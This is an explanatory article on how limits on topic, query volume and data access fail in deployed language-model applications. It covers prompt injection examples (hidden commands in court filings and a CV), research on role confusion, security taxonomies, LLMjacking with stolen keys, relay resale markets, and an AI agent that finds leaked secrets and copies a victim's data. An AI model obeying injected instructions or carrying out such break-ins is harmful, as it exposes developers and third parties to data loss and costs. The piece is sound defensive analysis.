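# Unrestricted Access to a Deployed Language Model: Topic, Query Volume and Data Reach

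## The application between a user and the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. Most people use such a model through an application, such as a shop's assistant, a coding tool or a search page. The developer is the company that builds and pays for the application. Often it did not make the model, and instead pays to use one from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by the token. The developer wants its users to reach the model only for certain purposes, at a certain rate and with access to certain data. If one of these limits fails, an attacker has unrestricted access in that respect, whether topic, query volume or data.

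Somebody sets each limit at a particular point between the user's text box and the model. For example, an invented online shop with 200,000 customers has an assistant on its website that answers questions about orders. A typical question uses about 300 tokens, including the answer and everything the application adds to the question. The provider charges an illustrative $10 per million tokens, so each question costs the shop 0.3 cents. Each visitor may send up to 30 messages an hour, so a visitor asking typical questions costs the shop at most 9 cents an hour. Visitors should see only their own orders, but the assistant queries the order database with a login that can read the orders of all 200,000 customers.

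### From the question to the bill

A customer signs in and asks where a parcel is. The browser sends the question to the shop's own server and not to the model provider, and the reason for the detour is the API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer to the provider. Anthropic's *API key best practices* likens the key to a credit card number, since anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the holder's account. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* accordingly tells developers never to put the key in a browser or a mobile app, where a malicious user could take it, and to route every request through a server of their own. (A thief who has the key can skip the application, and with it every limit that the application enforces.)

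The shop's server now assembles the model's input. The input begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here tell the model to answer only order questions and to discuss only the orders of the customer who is asking. Descriptions of the tools follow. Tools are functions in the shop's software that the model can call, and this shop has one, which looks up an order. Any earlier turns of the conversation come next, and then the customer's question. Many applications also use retrieval, fetching documents or records and adding them to the input before the model answers. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a shopping chatbot that picks the product name out of the customer's question, finds the product's description in a database and combines the question and description into the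 model's prompt.

When the model uses a tool, the data arrive after the first request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a sequence in which the application sends the question and the tool descriptions to the provider, and the model returns a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as an order number. The application runs the function and sends the result back in a second request, which the model uses to write its answer. One customer question therefore takes at least two requests to the provider, and the tool descriptions are also billed as input. More important for security, the model never accesses the database itself, because the shop's code carries out the proposed lookup with the shop's login.

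The answer returns through the shop's server, which can check or change it before the customer reads it, and the provider bills the tokens to the account that holds the key. Jiang and colleagues point out that the provider receives the assembled prompt rather than the customer's original message, and that the customer cannot tell how much of the reply came from the model. The provider therefore cannot independently tell who is asking. A developer can attach a stable pseudonym for each user to its requests, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes, but the pseudonym does not show whose orders that user may read.

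### Who sets the limits

The limit on topic comes mostly from the developer, who usually describes the application's scope, the set of tasks and topics it should handle, in the system prompt. Providers also have rules, but these concern harm. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, the model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safe alternative (OpenAI, 2025). A request for a wedding speech falls into none of these categories, so only the shop's own instruction would stop its assistant from writing one.

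The provider and the shop both limit query volume, but for different reasons. A rate limit is a cap on requests or tokens in a given period, and OpenAI's *Rate limits* says the provider sets such caps to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly among customers and manage the load on its machines. The caps apply to an organisation or a project, not to individual users. The provider therefore treats the shop and all its visitors as one customer, and the shop has to write and enforce the cap of 30 messages an hour itself. OpenAI tells developers to set such a limit for each user. It also approves a monthly spending ceiling for each organisation, but this has little to do with what a particular shop can afford to lose. The ceiling ranges from $100 on the lowest tiers to $200,000 for an account that has paid $1,000, which at the shop's invented price would buy about 33,000 and 67 million questions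 respectively.

The developer can therefore also set a spending limit, but only a hard limit caps the bill. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spend alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, whereas a hard limit makes further requests fail, with a small overshoot because enforcement is not instantaneous. Once reached, a hard limit also blocks every honest customer until the month ends or someone raises it.

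The developer, or whoever at the shop created the database login, again sets the limit on data. The gap that matters is between the assistant's data reach, which is everything the model can read or call up while answering, and the data the person asking is entitled to see. At the shop, the assistant can reach 200,000 customers' orders, while each customer is entitled to see only their own. Aalto University's *Attacking LLM Systems* treats leakage as often a problem of system design, in how the application assembles the model's input, controls access and keeps logs. *Web LLM attacks*, from the web-security company PortSwigger, goes further and advises developers to treat any interface the model can call as publicly accessible, and to put access checks in the software behind it instead of relying on the model to restrict its own access.

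Following the advice in OpenAI's guide to tools would have much the same effect. Where the application already has a value, such as an order number, its code should supply that value instead of the model. The shop's server already has the customer's identity from the sign-in. If the lookup function used that identity and returned only matching orders, nothing the visitor typed could change whose orders came back. In the invented shop, the function accepts any order number the model fills in, and only the sentence in the system prompt limits the lookup to orders belonging to the person asking.

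### Who stands to lose, and to whom

The developer pays the bill and has to answer to its customers for a leak. The model provider can lose capacity, as well as some of the model's value if a rival trains a copy on its answers. Other users' records are at risk, and they can lose service if someone else exhausts the developer's budget. People who have never used the application may also be harmed by its misuse, for example by receiving fraudulent messages that someone wrote with it.

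Outsiders can also be the attackers, because their writing reaches models they cannot access. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, reports two attempts in the courts. Lawyers in Brazil inserted a command into a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, but the system flagged and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and it took away his electronic filing privileges. If either attempt had worked, it would have harmed the opposing party.

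Because there are so many possible culprits and victims, security engineers judge a defence against a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by access and knowledge. One attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. Another can send a great many prompts and adapt each to the last reply. A third controls a webpage, an email or a support ticket that the model will read later, and an insider may have access to logs and stored data. The survey matches different defences to each. Limiting the query rate, for example, hampers an attacker who needs thousands of attempts but not one who needs a single planted email.

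The threat model that Jiang and colleagues chose shows how much depends on these assumptions. They assumed that the user and the model provider were honest, and that the attacker was either someone who controlled the application, possibly its developer, or an outsider who had tampered with its database. The attacker's aim was to steer customers, for instance towards a favoured product. In their test of a shopping chatbot running on GPT-4, human reviewers found the intended bias in none of the answers under normal conditions and in all of them once the attacker had altered the system prompt. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the defence they proposed is still instructive. It used digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has changed a message on its way. This is valuable against a dishonest developer, but when the customer is the attacker, a signature proves only that the attacker's own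 message arrived unchanged.

In the natural threat model for the invented shop, the attacker is a dishonest customer, and the developer and provider are honest. He has an ordinary account and a browser, can send 30 messages an hour, and has not seen the system prompt or the database. He may want a free general-purpose model, a large bill for the shop, or a stranger's address. In a variant, he can also write text, such as a delivery note, that the assistant will read while answering someone else.

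### Instructions and data in one stream

The shop has put its limits on topic and data in the system prompt, and both depend on the model prioritizing that prompt over the customer's messages. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker may type it into the chat (direct injection) or put it in a document, webpage or record that the application later feeds to the model (indirect injection).

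Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its provider's safety rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate the two but allow that they overlap, since an attacker can use an injection to achieve a jailbreak. A visitor who gets weapon-making instructions from the shop's assistant has broken the provider's rules, but one who talks it into looking up a neighbour's order may have broken none of them, because the assistant is meant to look up orders. Better safety training by the provider could therefore prevent every jailbreak and still fail to protect the neighbour's order.

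*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, argues that prompt injection is a lasting condition, not a bug awaiting a fix. In it, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), disputes the comparison with SQL injection that comes naturally to security professionals. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

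David C argues that prompt injection has no remedy like the one for SQL injection, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives that line in the same sequence as the recruiter's instruction. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to favour the real instruction or scan for suspicious phrases, but these measures try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. David C is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them in endless ways. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that developers can mitigate SQL injection.

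That argument rests on how the models work, but training might still teach a model to respect the boundary reliably. Providers are trying to do this by using role tags to label each stretch of input as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and by training the model to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should prioritize the instruction with the higher level when two conflict.

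*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how well the tags work. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only from the tags. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as its own reasoning when tagged normally, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The tags made almost no difference because the model assigned roles by how the text sounded.

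Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make a model-driven agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also reworded injected text that imitated a trusted role, keeping its argument but removing the role's style, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

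Ye and colleagues also found, in the providers' favour, that most of the models they tested gave way to ordinary injections hidden in a webpage in no more than 2% of attempts, although gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. They suspect that the models have memorised familiar attacks, and cite other work in which human testers got past well-defended models nearly every time. They tested nothing later than the GPT-5 family of 2025, and newer models may do better. Loyola Marymount University's course notes on language model security compare system prompts to checks that run in a visitor's own browser. The comparison is a little harsh, since a visitor can switch such checks off, while a model will often resist attempts to get around its system prompt. Still, a developer cannot count on a limit that exists only in the system prompt to hold every time.

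David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. He would then focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do when tricked. He also endorses a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's assistant would have only a customer's own permissions while answering that customer, but the shop has given it permission to read everyone's orders in every conversation.

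## What counts as unrestricted access

When a developer limits an application, the developer is deciding which requests should get an answer. For any one user, intended access is therefore a set of permitted requests. Three properties of a request settle whether it belongs to the set: its topic, its place in the user's usage count and the data it draws on. Let T stand for the application's scope, N for the user's allowance in the current period, and E for the user's entitlement, the data that this particular user may see. A request with topic t, place n in the count and data D belongs to the set when

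t ∈ T, n ≤ N and D ⊆ E.

The topic must fall within the scope T, the query count must not exceed the allowance N, and every piece of data must lie within the entitlement E. At the invented shop, T is questions about orders, N is 30 messages an hour, and E is the customer's own orders. A customer's twelfth question this hour, about her own parcel, meets all three conditions. A request that fails any one of them is outside the set.

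An attacker breaches a limit when he gets an answer to even one request outside it. His access is unrestricted in that dimension when the limit no longer constrains him, so that he can pick any topic, keep asking, or call up any record. Limits not set by the developer may still apply. The provider's safety rules may block some topics, its spending ceiling may end a long run of queries, and the attacker cannot get records that the database login cannot read. Unrestricted access to data at the shop therefore means access to the orders of all 200,000 customers, which is the assistant's whole data reach. A breach that falls short of this can still be serious, since one stranger's address may be all the attacker wanted. It can also be minor, as with a 31st message, which costs the shop 0.3 cents.

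Many real failures fall between a cap that works as intended and no cap at all. A customer who opens a second account is still limited, but to 60 messages an hour, twice the intended number. If accounts are free and a script can open thousands of them, the cap doesn't limit anyone who has such a script.

T, N and E are the limits the developer intends, which may differ from those the software enforces. If they were defined as what the software enforces, the shop's data limit could never fail, because the shop's lookup function accepts any order number and so every order in the database would count as permitted.

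### Neighbouring ideas

Having a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, is different from having unrestricted access to a deployed model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and ask about anything, as often as their hardware allows, because no developer controls their use. But they pay for the computing themselves, and the weights do not give them access to the shop's database. An attacker who has escaped all three of the shop's limits can query the model at the shop's expense and read its customers' orders, but has no copy of the weights.

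Researchers' term "black-box access" mainly concerns what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's workings, and white-box when he knows all of them. They list query access separately, as the ability to submit queries and receive the model's outputs. These definitions come from their chapter on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but they apply easily to language models too. None of them specifies how many queries the attacker may send, on what subject or about whose data, so the shop's dishonest customer is a black-box attacker whether he can send 30 messages an hour or 30 million.

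Unrestricted access is also not the same as breaking the provider's safety rules, as the wedding speech example showed. Conversely, a general chat application that permits every topic the provider allows has no narrower scope to escape, but a user can still break the provider's rules with it.

Ordinary denial of service deprives other people of a service, and the attacker need not get any answers from the model. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who intercepts a user's prompt and discards it, so the service fails for that user even though the attacker has sent no query. An attacker with unlimited queries does get answers, and honest customers may notice nothing while the bill grows. Denial of service and unlimited querying overlap when the attacker's queries slow the service for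 everyone or use up a hard spending limit. They also overlap in denial of wallet, where the attacker's purpose is to run up the bill.

### The eight combinations

The three conditions are logically independent, meaning that whether a request meets one doesn't determine whether it meets either of the others. Proving this requires only one possible case for each combination of limits that hold and limits that fail. In the table, "he" is the dishonest customer.

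| Topic limit | Query limit | Data limit | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | holds | A customer asks where her own parcel is. |
| fails | holds | holds | He has the assistant write essays and computer programs, at no more than 30 messages an hour, and sees no orders but his own. |
| holds | fails | holds | His script asks about his own parcel 100,000 times in a night, which costs the shop $300. |
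| holds | holds | fails | He asks about any order number he likes and reads up to 30 strangers' orders an hour. |
| fails | fails | holds | He puts the assistant behind a website of his own as a free chatbot for any subject, but it can look up only his orders. |
| fails | holds | fails | At no more than 30 messages an hour, he has the assistant write poems about strangers' purchases. |
| holds | fails | fails | His script collects one order from each of the 200,000 customers. |
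| fails | fails | fails | His free chatbot answers on any subject, without a cap, and will look up anyone's order. |

The limits can still affect one another in practice. At 30 questions an hour, a single account would need about 278 days to collect one order from each of the 200,000 customers. A working query cap therefore slows the loss of data but cannot protect any particular record. One fault can also remove two limits at once. A thief with the shop's API key escapes both the topic instruction and the hourly cap, but the key does not include the database login. The logical independence of the dimensions therefore does not show that each needs its own defence.

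### Hard cases

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for a cake recipe and gets one. The answer breaches the topic limit because a recipe is not an order question, but the customer is hardly an attacker. She has tricked nobody, and a recipe of 500 tokens costs the shop half a cent. One recipe also doesn't show that access is unrestricted, because the assistant might still refuse to draft a contract or write a program. Someone would have to try other subjects to find out. If the assistant never refuses a request because of its topic, the limit has no effect, whether or not the person who discovers this meant any harm. If the shop sells baking tins and is glad to have its assistant hand out recipes, the shop's intended scope is wider than the one in its system prompt, and the prompt needs correcting.

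A loyal customer has 500 genuine questions about her own orders. Answering them would cost the shop $1.50 and use up 17 hourly allowances. If she spreads them over a month, every request is permitted and no limit has failed, however unusual the total. If she gets all 500 answers within an hour, the cap has failed, and her honesty does not change that, since a script could use the same gap. Her motives do matter when the shop decides what to do about her account.

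Entitlement is harder to define than a number of messages. Suppose a company's internal assistant searches documents with the permissions of the employee who is asking. A payroll file has been mistakenly set so that all staff can open it, and an employee's innocent question about pay brings it up. The assistant checked her permission and found that she had access. The answer still drew on data outside E, because entitlement depends on what the company intends, and nobody there decided that she should see her colleagues' salaries. The permission records are only evidence of that intent, and here they are wrong. This is a breach, but it falls well short of unrestricted access because the permissions on other files still hold. The company should correct the setting, since a better model would not have prevented the breach.

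If a developer never stated a limit, whether access counts as unrestricted depends on the dimension. The developer of a general chat product may have left the topic open deliberately. A shop's assistant with an empty system prompt still has an evident purpose, and a school essay falls outside it, even if the boundary is vague. For volume, there may be no specific number of queries that is too many, although the developer's budget is finite. An implied limit is clearest for data, because the other customers never agreed to let strangers read their orders, and their claim to privacy does not depend on what the developer wrote down. Access is best called unrestricted wherever the application's purpose or other people's rights make a limit evident and nothing enforces it. Such a limit was never enforced in the first place, but an attacker can do the same things as if an enforced limit had failed.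 Where no limit is evident, broad access is simply what the developer offers.

The shop might also build its assistant on a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-20b. The definition still applies, since T, N and E are properties of the application, not the model. But the attacker could run the same model himself, so off-purpose use gains him little beyond computing that the shop pays for. Copying the model through its answers, known as distillation, would be pointless unless the shop had trained it further. The orders are as sensitive as before, because they are in the shop's database, not in the model.

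### How existing taxonomies divide the ground

Security practitioners have several ways of classifying attacks on language model applications, but the main ones do not sort them by topic, volume and data. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of practitioners, publishes a ranked list of ten risks. OWASP (2023) had one entry for model denial of service, which covered degraded service and high costs, and another for model theft, which covered unauthorised access to a proprietary model as well as copying or removing it. The 2025 edition dropped both headings. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups cost, denial of service and model copying because all three depend on an application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. Under that wording, an application with no cap on use is vulnerable even if nobody has attacked it.

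Unbounded consumption comes closest to the query dimension, but the fit is loose. The entry combines losses to different people: the developer pays the bill, other customers lose the service, and the model's owner is harmed by copying. It also covers more than the number of queries, since one of its scenarios is a single very large input. A thief who copies the weights from a server makes no queries. The 2023 entry on theft clearly covered this case, but the 2025 entry addresses it mainly through its advice on controlling access to model repositories.

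OWASP (2026) released another edition in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new text, reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and that its emphasis moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry. An attacker can set off expensive computation while spending almost nothing, so a cap on the number of requests is no longer enough, and the entry calls for controls that take account of tokens. The shop has this weakness. Thirty messages of 100,000 tokens each would cost it $30 an hour instead of 9 cents without exceeding the sender's allowance. N protects the budget only if the developer counts a quantity that rises with cost, such as tokens.

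The entries that bear most directly on each dimension are these:

| Dimension | OWASP, 2025 | OWASP, 2026 | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | No entry of its own; prompt injection (1st) is one means | No entry of its own; prompt injection (1st) is one means | Misuse, if read broadly |
| Query volume | Unbounded consumption (10th) | Unbounded consumption (6th) | Query access, as a capability; availability, for some of the effects |
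| Data | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd), excessive agency (6th), system prompt leakage (7th), vector and embedding weaknesses (8th) | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd), excessive agency (3rd), hidden context exposure (8th), vector and embedding weaknesses (9th) | Privacy |

The ranks are weak evidence of how often each limit fails. In the 2026 edition, according to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carried three quarters of the weight. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. The edition attributes this to companies' efforts to defend against it. But the databases may also miss many incidents, since a shop seems unlikely to report a vulnerability when people use its assistant to write essays.

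The lists cover topic less well than query volume or data reach. Prompt injection is a way around restrictions rather than a kind of loss. It can defeat the shop's instructions on topic and data, but not a message cap that the server enforces, and the customer who wanted a cake recipe didn't use it. Derner and colleagues come closer to covering topic when they define prompt injection as making a model carry out tasks outside its intended use. They classify it as an attack on integrity, which information security traditionally groups with confidentiality and availability. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, describes attackers who "reprogram" a public model to perform another machine-learning task, such as making an image classifier count squares. Academics have done this, but nccdavid expects it to be difficult against systems in production.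 Most of that difficulty disappears with a language model, because the model can already do the other task and the attacker may only have to ask.

The NIST taxonomy has a category, misuse, that might cover off-purpose use. In a presentation of the taxonomy, Vassilev defined misuse as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner places on its use. Read literally, this includes getting essays from the shop's assistant. But his example was restrictions that prevent harmful outputs. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's co-authors, explains misuse as the creation of harmful content, which would exclude such essays.

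The same taxonomy spreads query volume across several categories, because Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's objective and sending many queries can serve different objectives. They treat slowing a system down as an attack on availability. They classify model extraction, which uses queries to learn about a model's inner workings, under privacy, because they apply that word to secrets about the model as well as to personal data. Their index lists model extraction under predictive systems but has no separate entry for it under generative ones.

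By contrast, more than one OWASP entry covers data access. The closest match for a model that can reach data its user isn't entitled to is excessive agency. nccdavid uses the same name for a model with access to resources beyond those of the user's account, and recommends denying a model anything that an attacker should not have. But OWASP's entry also covers actions, such as changing files or sending emails, which the dimensions of topic, query volume and data reach don't cover. An assistant that could cancel orders might cancel one wrongly while staying within all three limits. The shop's assistant can only look things up, but a developer whose tools can change things also needs to limit what those tools may change.

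MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, classifies what attackers do and illustrates it with case studies. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 of these cases with the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven alignment. Some OWASP categories had little representation in ATLAS, while OWASP did not cover attackers' preparations. Preparation also keeps ATLAS from matching the three dimensions neatly. An attacker who finds out which tools the shop's assistant can call may not have exceeded any limit yet, but he could later use that knowledge to access orders or run up the bill. Prompt injection, which has its own entry in ATLAS, can also serve more than one purpose. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS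 and NIST's, so a developer who knows which limit has failed can look up the controls that each framework recommends.

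## Ways around the application: exposed endpoints, stolen keys and resold access

The shop's dishonest customer can reach the model without using the chat window or even the shop's website. Attackers reach the model behind an application by four routes. These differ in how much of the developer's software a request passes through, and a limit applies only to requests that pass through the part enforcing it.

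### Four routes to the model

The customer can try prompt injection in the chat window, which may defeat the limits on topic and data but not the server's cap of 30 messages an hour.

He can also bypass the chat window and send requests directly to the shop's server. When a customer presses "send", the page in her browser sends a request to an endpoint, a web address where the server accepts requests from software. Any other program can send the same request. The server still adds the system prompt, and it still stops after the 30th message if it counts the messages itself. If the page enforced the limit, for example by locking the send button, the limit no longer applies. An endpoint that requires no sign-in is hard to protect even with a count on the server, because the server cannot reliably tell one visitor from another.

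The third route avoids the application. Some companies run a downloadable model on their own machines. Others run a gateway, a program that collects requests from several applications and forwards them to model providers using the company's keys. If the model server or gateway accepts requests from anyone on the internet, an attacker can send it anything.

The fourth route requires a stolen secret, which may be an API key or a credential for the company's account with a cloud provider. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models alongside storage and databases.

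| Route | Topic limit | Query limit | Data limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the assistant in its chat window | Fails if the model gives way | Holds if the server counts messages | Fails if the model gives way and the lookup does not check who is asking |
| Calling the endpoint from other software | As in the chat window | Fails if only the web page enforced it, or if the server cannot tell users apart | As in the chat window |
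| Finding an unprotected model server or gateway | Gone | Gone, up to the capacity of the hardware or the account | Holds unless the server stores conversations or connects to data |
| Using a stolen key or cloud credential | Gone | Gone, up to the account's own limits | Holds unless the credential also opens the data |

The shop's server applies the topic and query limits, so a thief who uses a stolen key to send requests straight to the provider avoids both. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not hinder him, because he has no one else's instructions to overcome.

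The API key does not give access to the order database, which needs a separate login. A cloud credential can be more dangerous, because it may give access to any combination of models, storage and databases. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an intruder who moved from the victim's AI services to its data warehouse and searched there for administrator passwords and sensitive columns. A stolen credential's reach depends on its permissions, which were often set long before the company considered using a model.

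### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run a language model at someone else's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, in *LLMjacking*, after it observed attackers breaking in through a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The attackers stole cloud credentials and tried them on ten hosted model services. They also ran a reverse proxy, a server that forwards each incoming request under a stolen credential, which let them share access without revealing the credentials. According to Wiz, another cloud security company, attackers of this kind sometimes used a script to check what the credentials allowed without running any queries, most likely to avoid notice.

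Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day. Both figures are potential costs, not actual bills. The report also found attackers trying to switch on models that the victim had never enabled, and selling access to people banned by providers or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

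Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) gives a better measurement, taken from a proxy with a public usage counter. The operator sold 30 days of access for $30. In four and a half days the proxy handled about 2.2 billion tokens, which cost $21,868 according to the counter. That figure treats every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig used the average of the two prices and got nearly $50,000, which is probably too high because a chat application resends earlier turns as input with each new message, so input usually outweighs output. The true cost was therefore probably between $5,000 and $11,000 a day. Amazon's hosted models accounted for about four fifths of the counter's total, and the proxy listed only one Amazon key at the time, so a single account holder may have paid for most of the usage.

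Microsoft sued one group of this kind in December 2024. According to Sysdig's summary of the complaint, the defendants stole credentials, used them to abuse Microsoft's generative AI services and produced abusive content with the image generator DALL-E. Members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, altered what the services would produce and resold access to them. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

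A stolen key does not remove the provider's safety rules, so the group still had to get around them. Some accounts have looser rules than others, and Sysdig found a tool that checked whether a stolen Azure account had content filtering on. The seizure disrupted one group's business but did not end the trade. Sysdig counted more than 20 proxies of the same type in its report of 7 February 2025.

By the start of 2026 attackers were also selling access to unsecured AI servers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that their company, Pillar Security, set up decoys that looked like such servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. One operation typically began testing a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity. It supplied a marketplace that offered discounted access to models from more than 30 providers, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and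 accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Pillar calls this the first LLMjacking marketplace traced to a named operator, although the name is an alias.

The 35,000 sessions came from several attackers. By late January, a separate campaign to find servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, produced 60% of the traffic. An exposed MCP server may let an outsider read files or query a database directly, so the third route can also break the data limit. The traffic was recorded on decoys, so it shows attempted attacks rather than losses. But Cohen and Fogel list customer-support and sales chatbots without sign-in or rate limits among the weaknesses being actively exploited, and a shop is more likely to have such a chatbot than its own model server.

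In August 2026 Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same business as "token jacking". In cases it handled, attackers connected accidentally exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Other attackers bought or stole developers' own accounts, which let them create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. Attackers also got credentials through malicious code packages. When a developer installs one, it copies the credentials on the developer's machine and infects the software he publishes next.

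Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) followed in November, based partly on the casework of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Help Net Security reports that someone supplying stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Each call cost about $2, compared with 0.3 cents for a question at the invented shop, so the buyers must have been sending very long inputs, using expensive models or both. Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google infers from the gap that the service could profit only by using stolen keys. The price alone does not prove this, since resellers have other cheap sources, but Google also traced stolen keys to the service, and Jet Night's repeated outages are consistent with victims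 revoking their keys.

In several of Mandiant's cases the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. A company can therefore suffer LLMjacking without having built anything on a language model.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, lists three more losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The cases of nearly $1 million may overlap, and security vendors have an interest in publicising the largest losses. The reported losses show how much a victim can lose in a day, but nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Demand seems to be growing. *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl, reports Google's finding that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums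 more than doubled in 2026.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers searching GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for another kind of credential, the secrets of OAuth applications. These are programs that can sign in to a company's systems on their own account. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which a language model plans and carries out a break-in. In one case reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), five minutes after starting its search, the agent had found a secret, signed in and begun copying data from the store where the victim kept its keys and passwords. When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, it switched to the right one in about 28 seconds. The secret gave access to company data and was not an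 AI key that could run a model on the victim's account, but whoever searches public code for one kind of secret will come across the other.

### The relay market

Some cheap access comes through relays rather than break-ins. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a relay, or "transfer station", as an overseas server that forwards a customer's request to the provider as if it came from the relay's own location, then returns the answer. Customers in China pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and need neither a foreign credit card nor a way around the provider's regional block. ChinaTalk reports that they usually pay about 10% of the official price.

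In July 2026, Matt Lenhard investigated how resellers can offer discounted access, drawing mainly on a Chinese-language forum thread. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, resellers abuse free trials, pass their customers' requests through unprotected support bots, and pay with stolen cards or reverse the card payment afterwards. The provider bears the cost of free trials and probably most of the cost of reversed payments, while a support bot's developer pays for each answer it gives to a reseller's customers.

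skybrian, in a discussion post under the same title, quotes one of Lenhard's prices: 425 yuan for $3,333 of official Anthropic credit. The article puts this at roughly 13 cents on the dollar, but 425 yuan is only about $60, so the real price appears to have been less than 2 cents. A reseller who paid the provider in full could not charge that.

Supplying fake accounts has become a trade in itself. *Dark Token Economy*, by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, describes suppliers of face videos and identity scans, suppliers of phone numbers for verification, and account farmers who put these together. Resellers also split one paid subscription among many users and resell credits meant for students and start-ups. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. That raises the price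 of a fake account, but the face videos already on sale could be used to get past the selfie check. The check also doesn't prevent anyone from using a stolen key or an open support bot.

Many buyers are ordinary developers, students and academics who want a lower price or live where providers do not sell. Others collect the models' answers to train their own models. Sysdig's February 2025 report found another group in communities that use models for sexual content and role-play. Buyers may not know whether the access is stolen, or may prefer not to ask.

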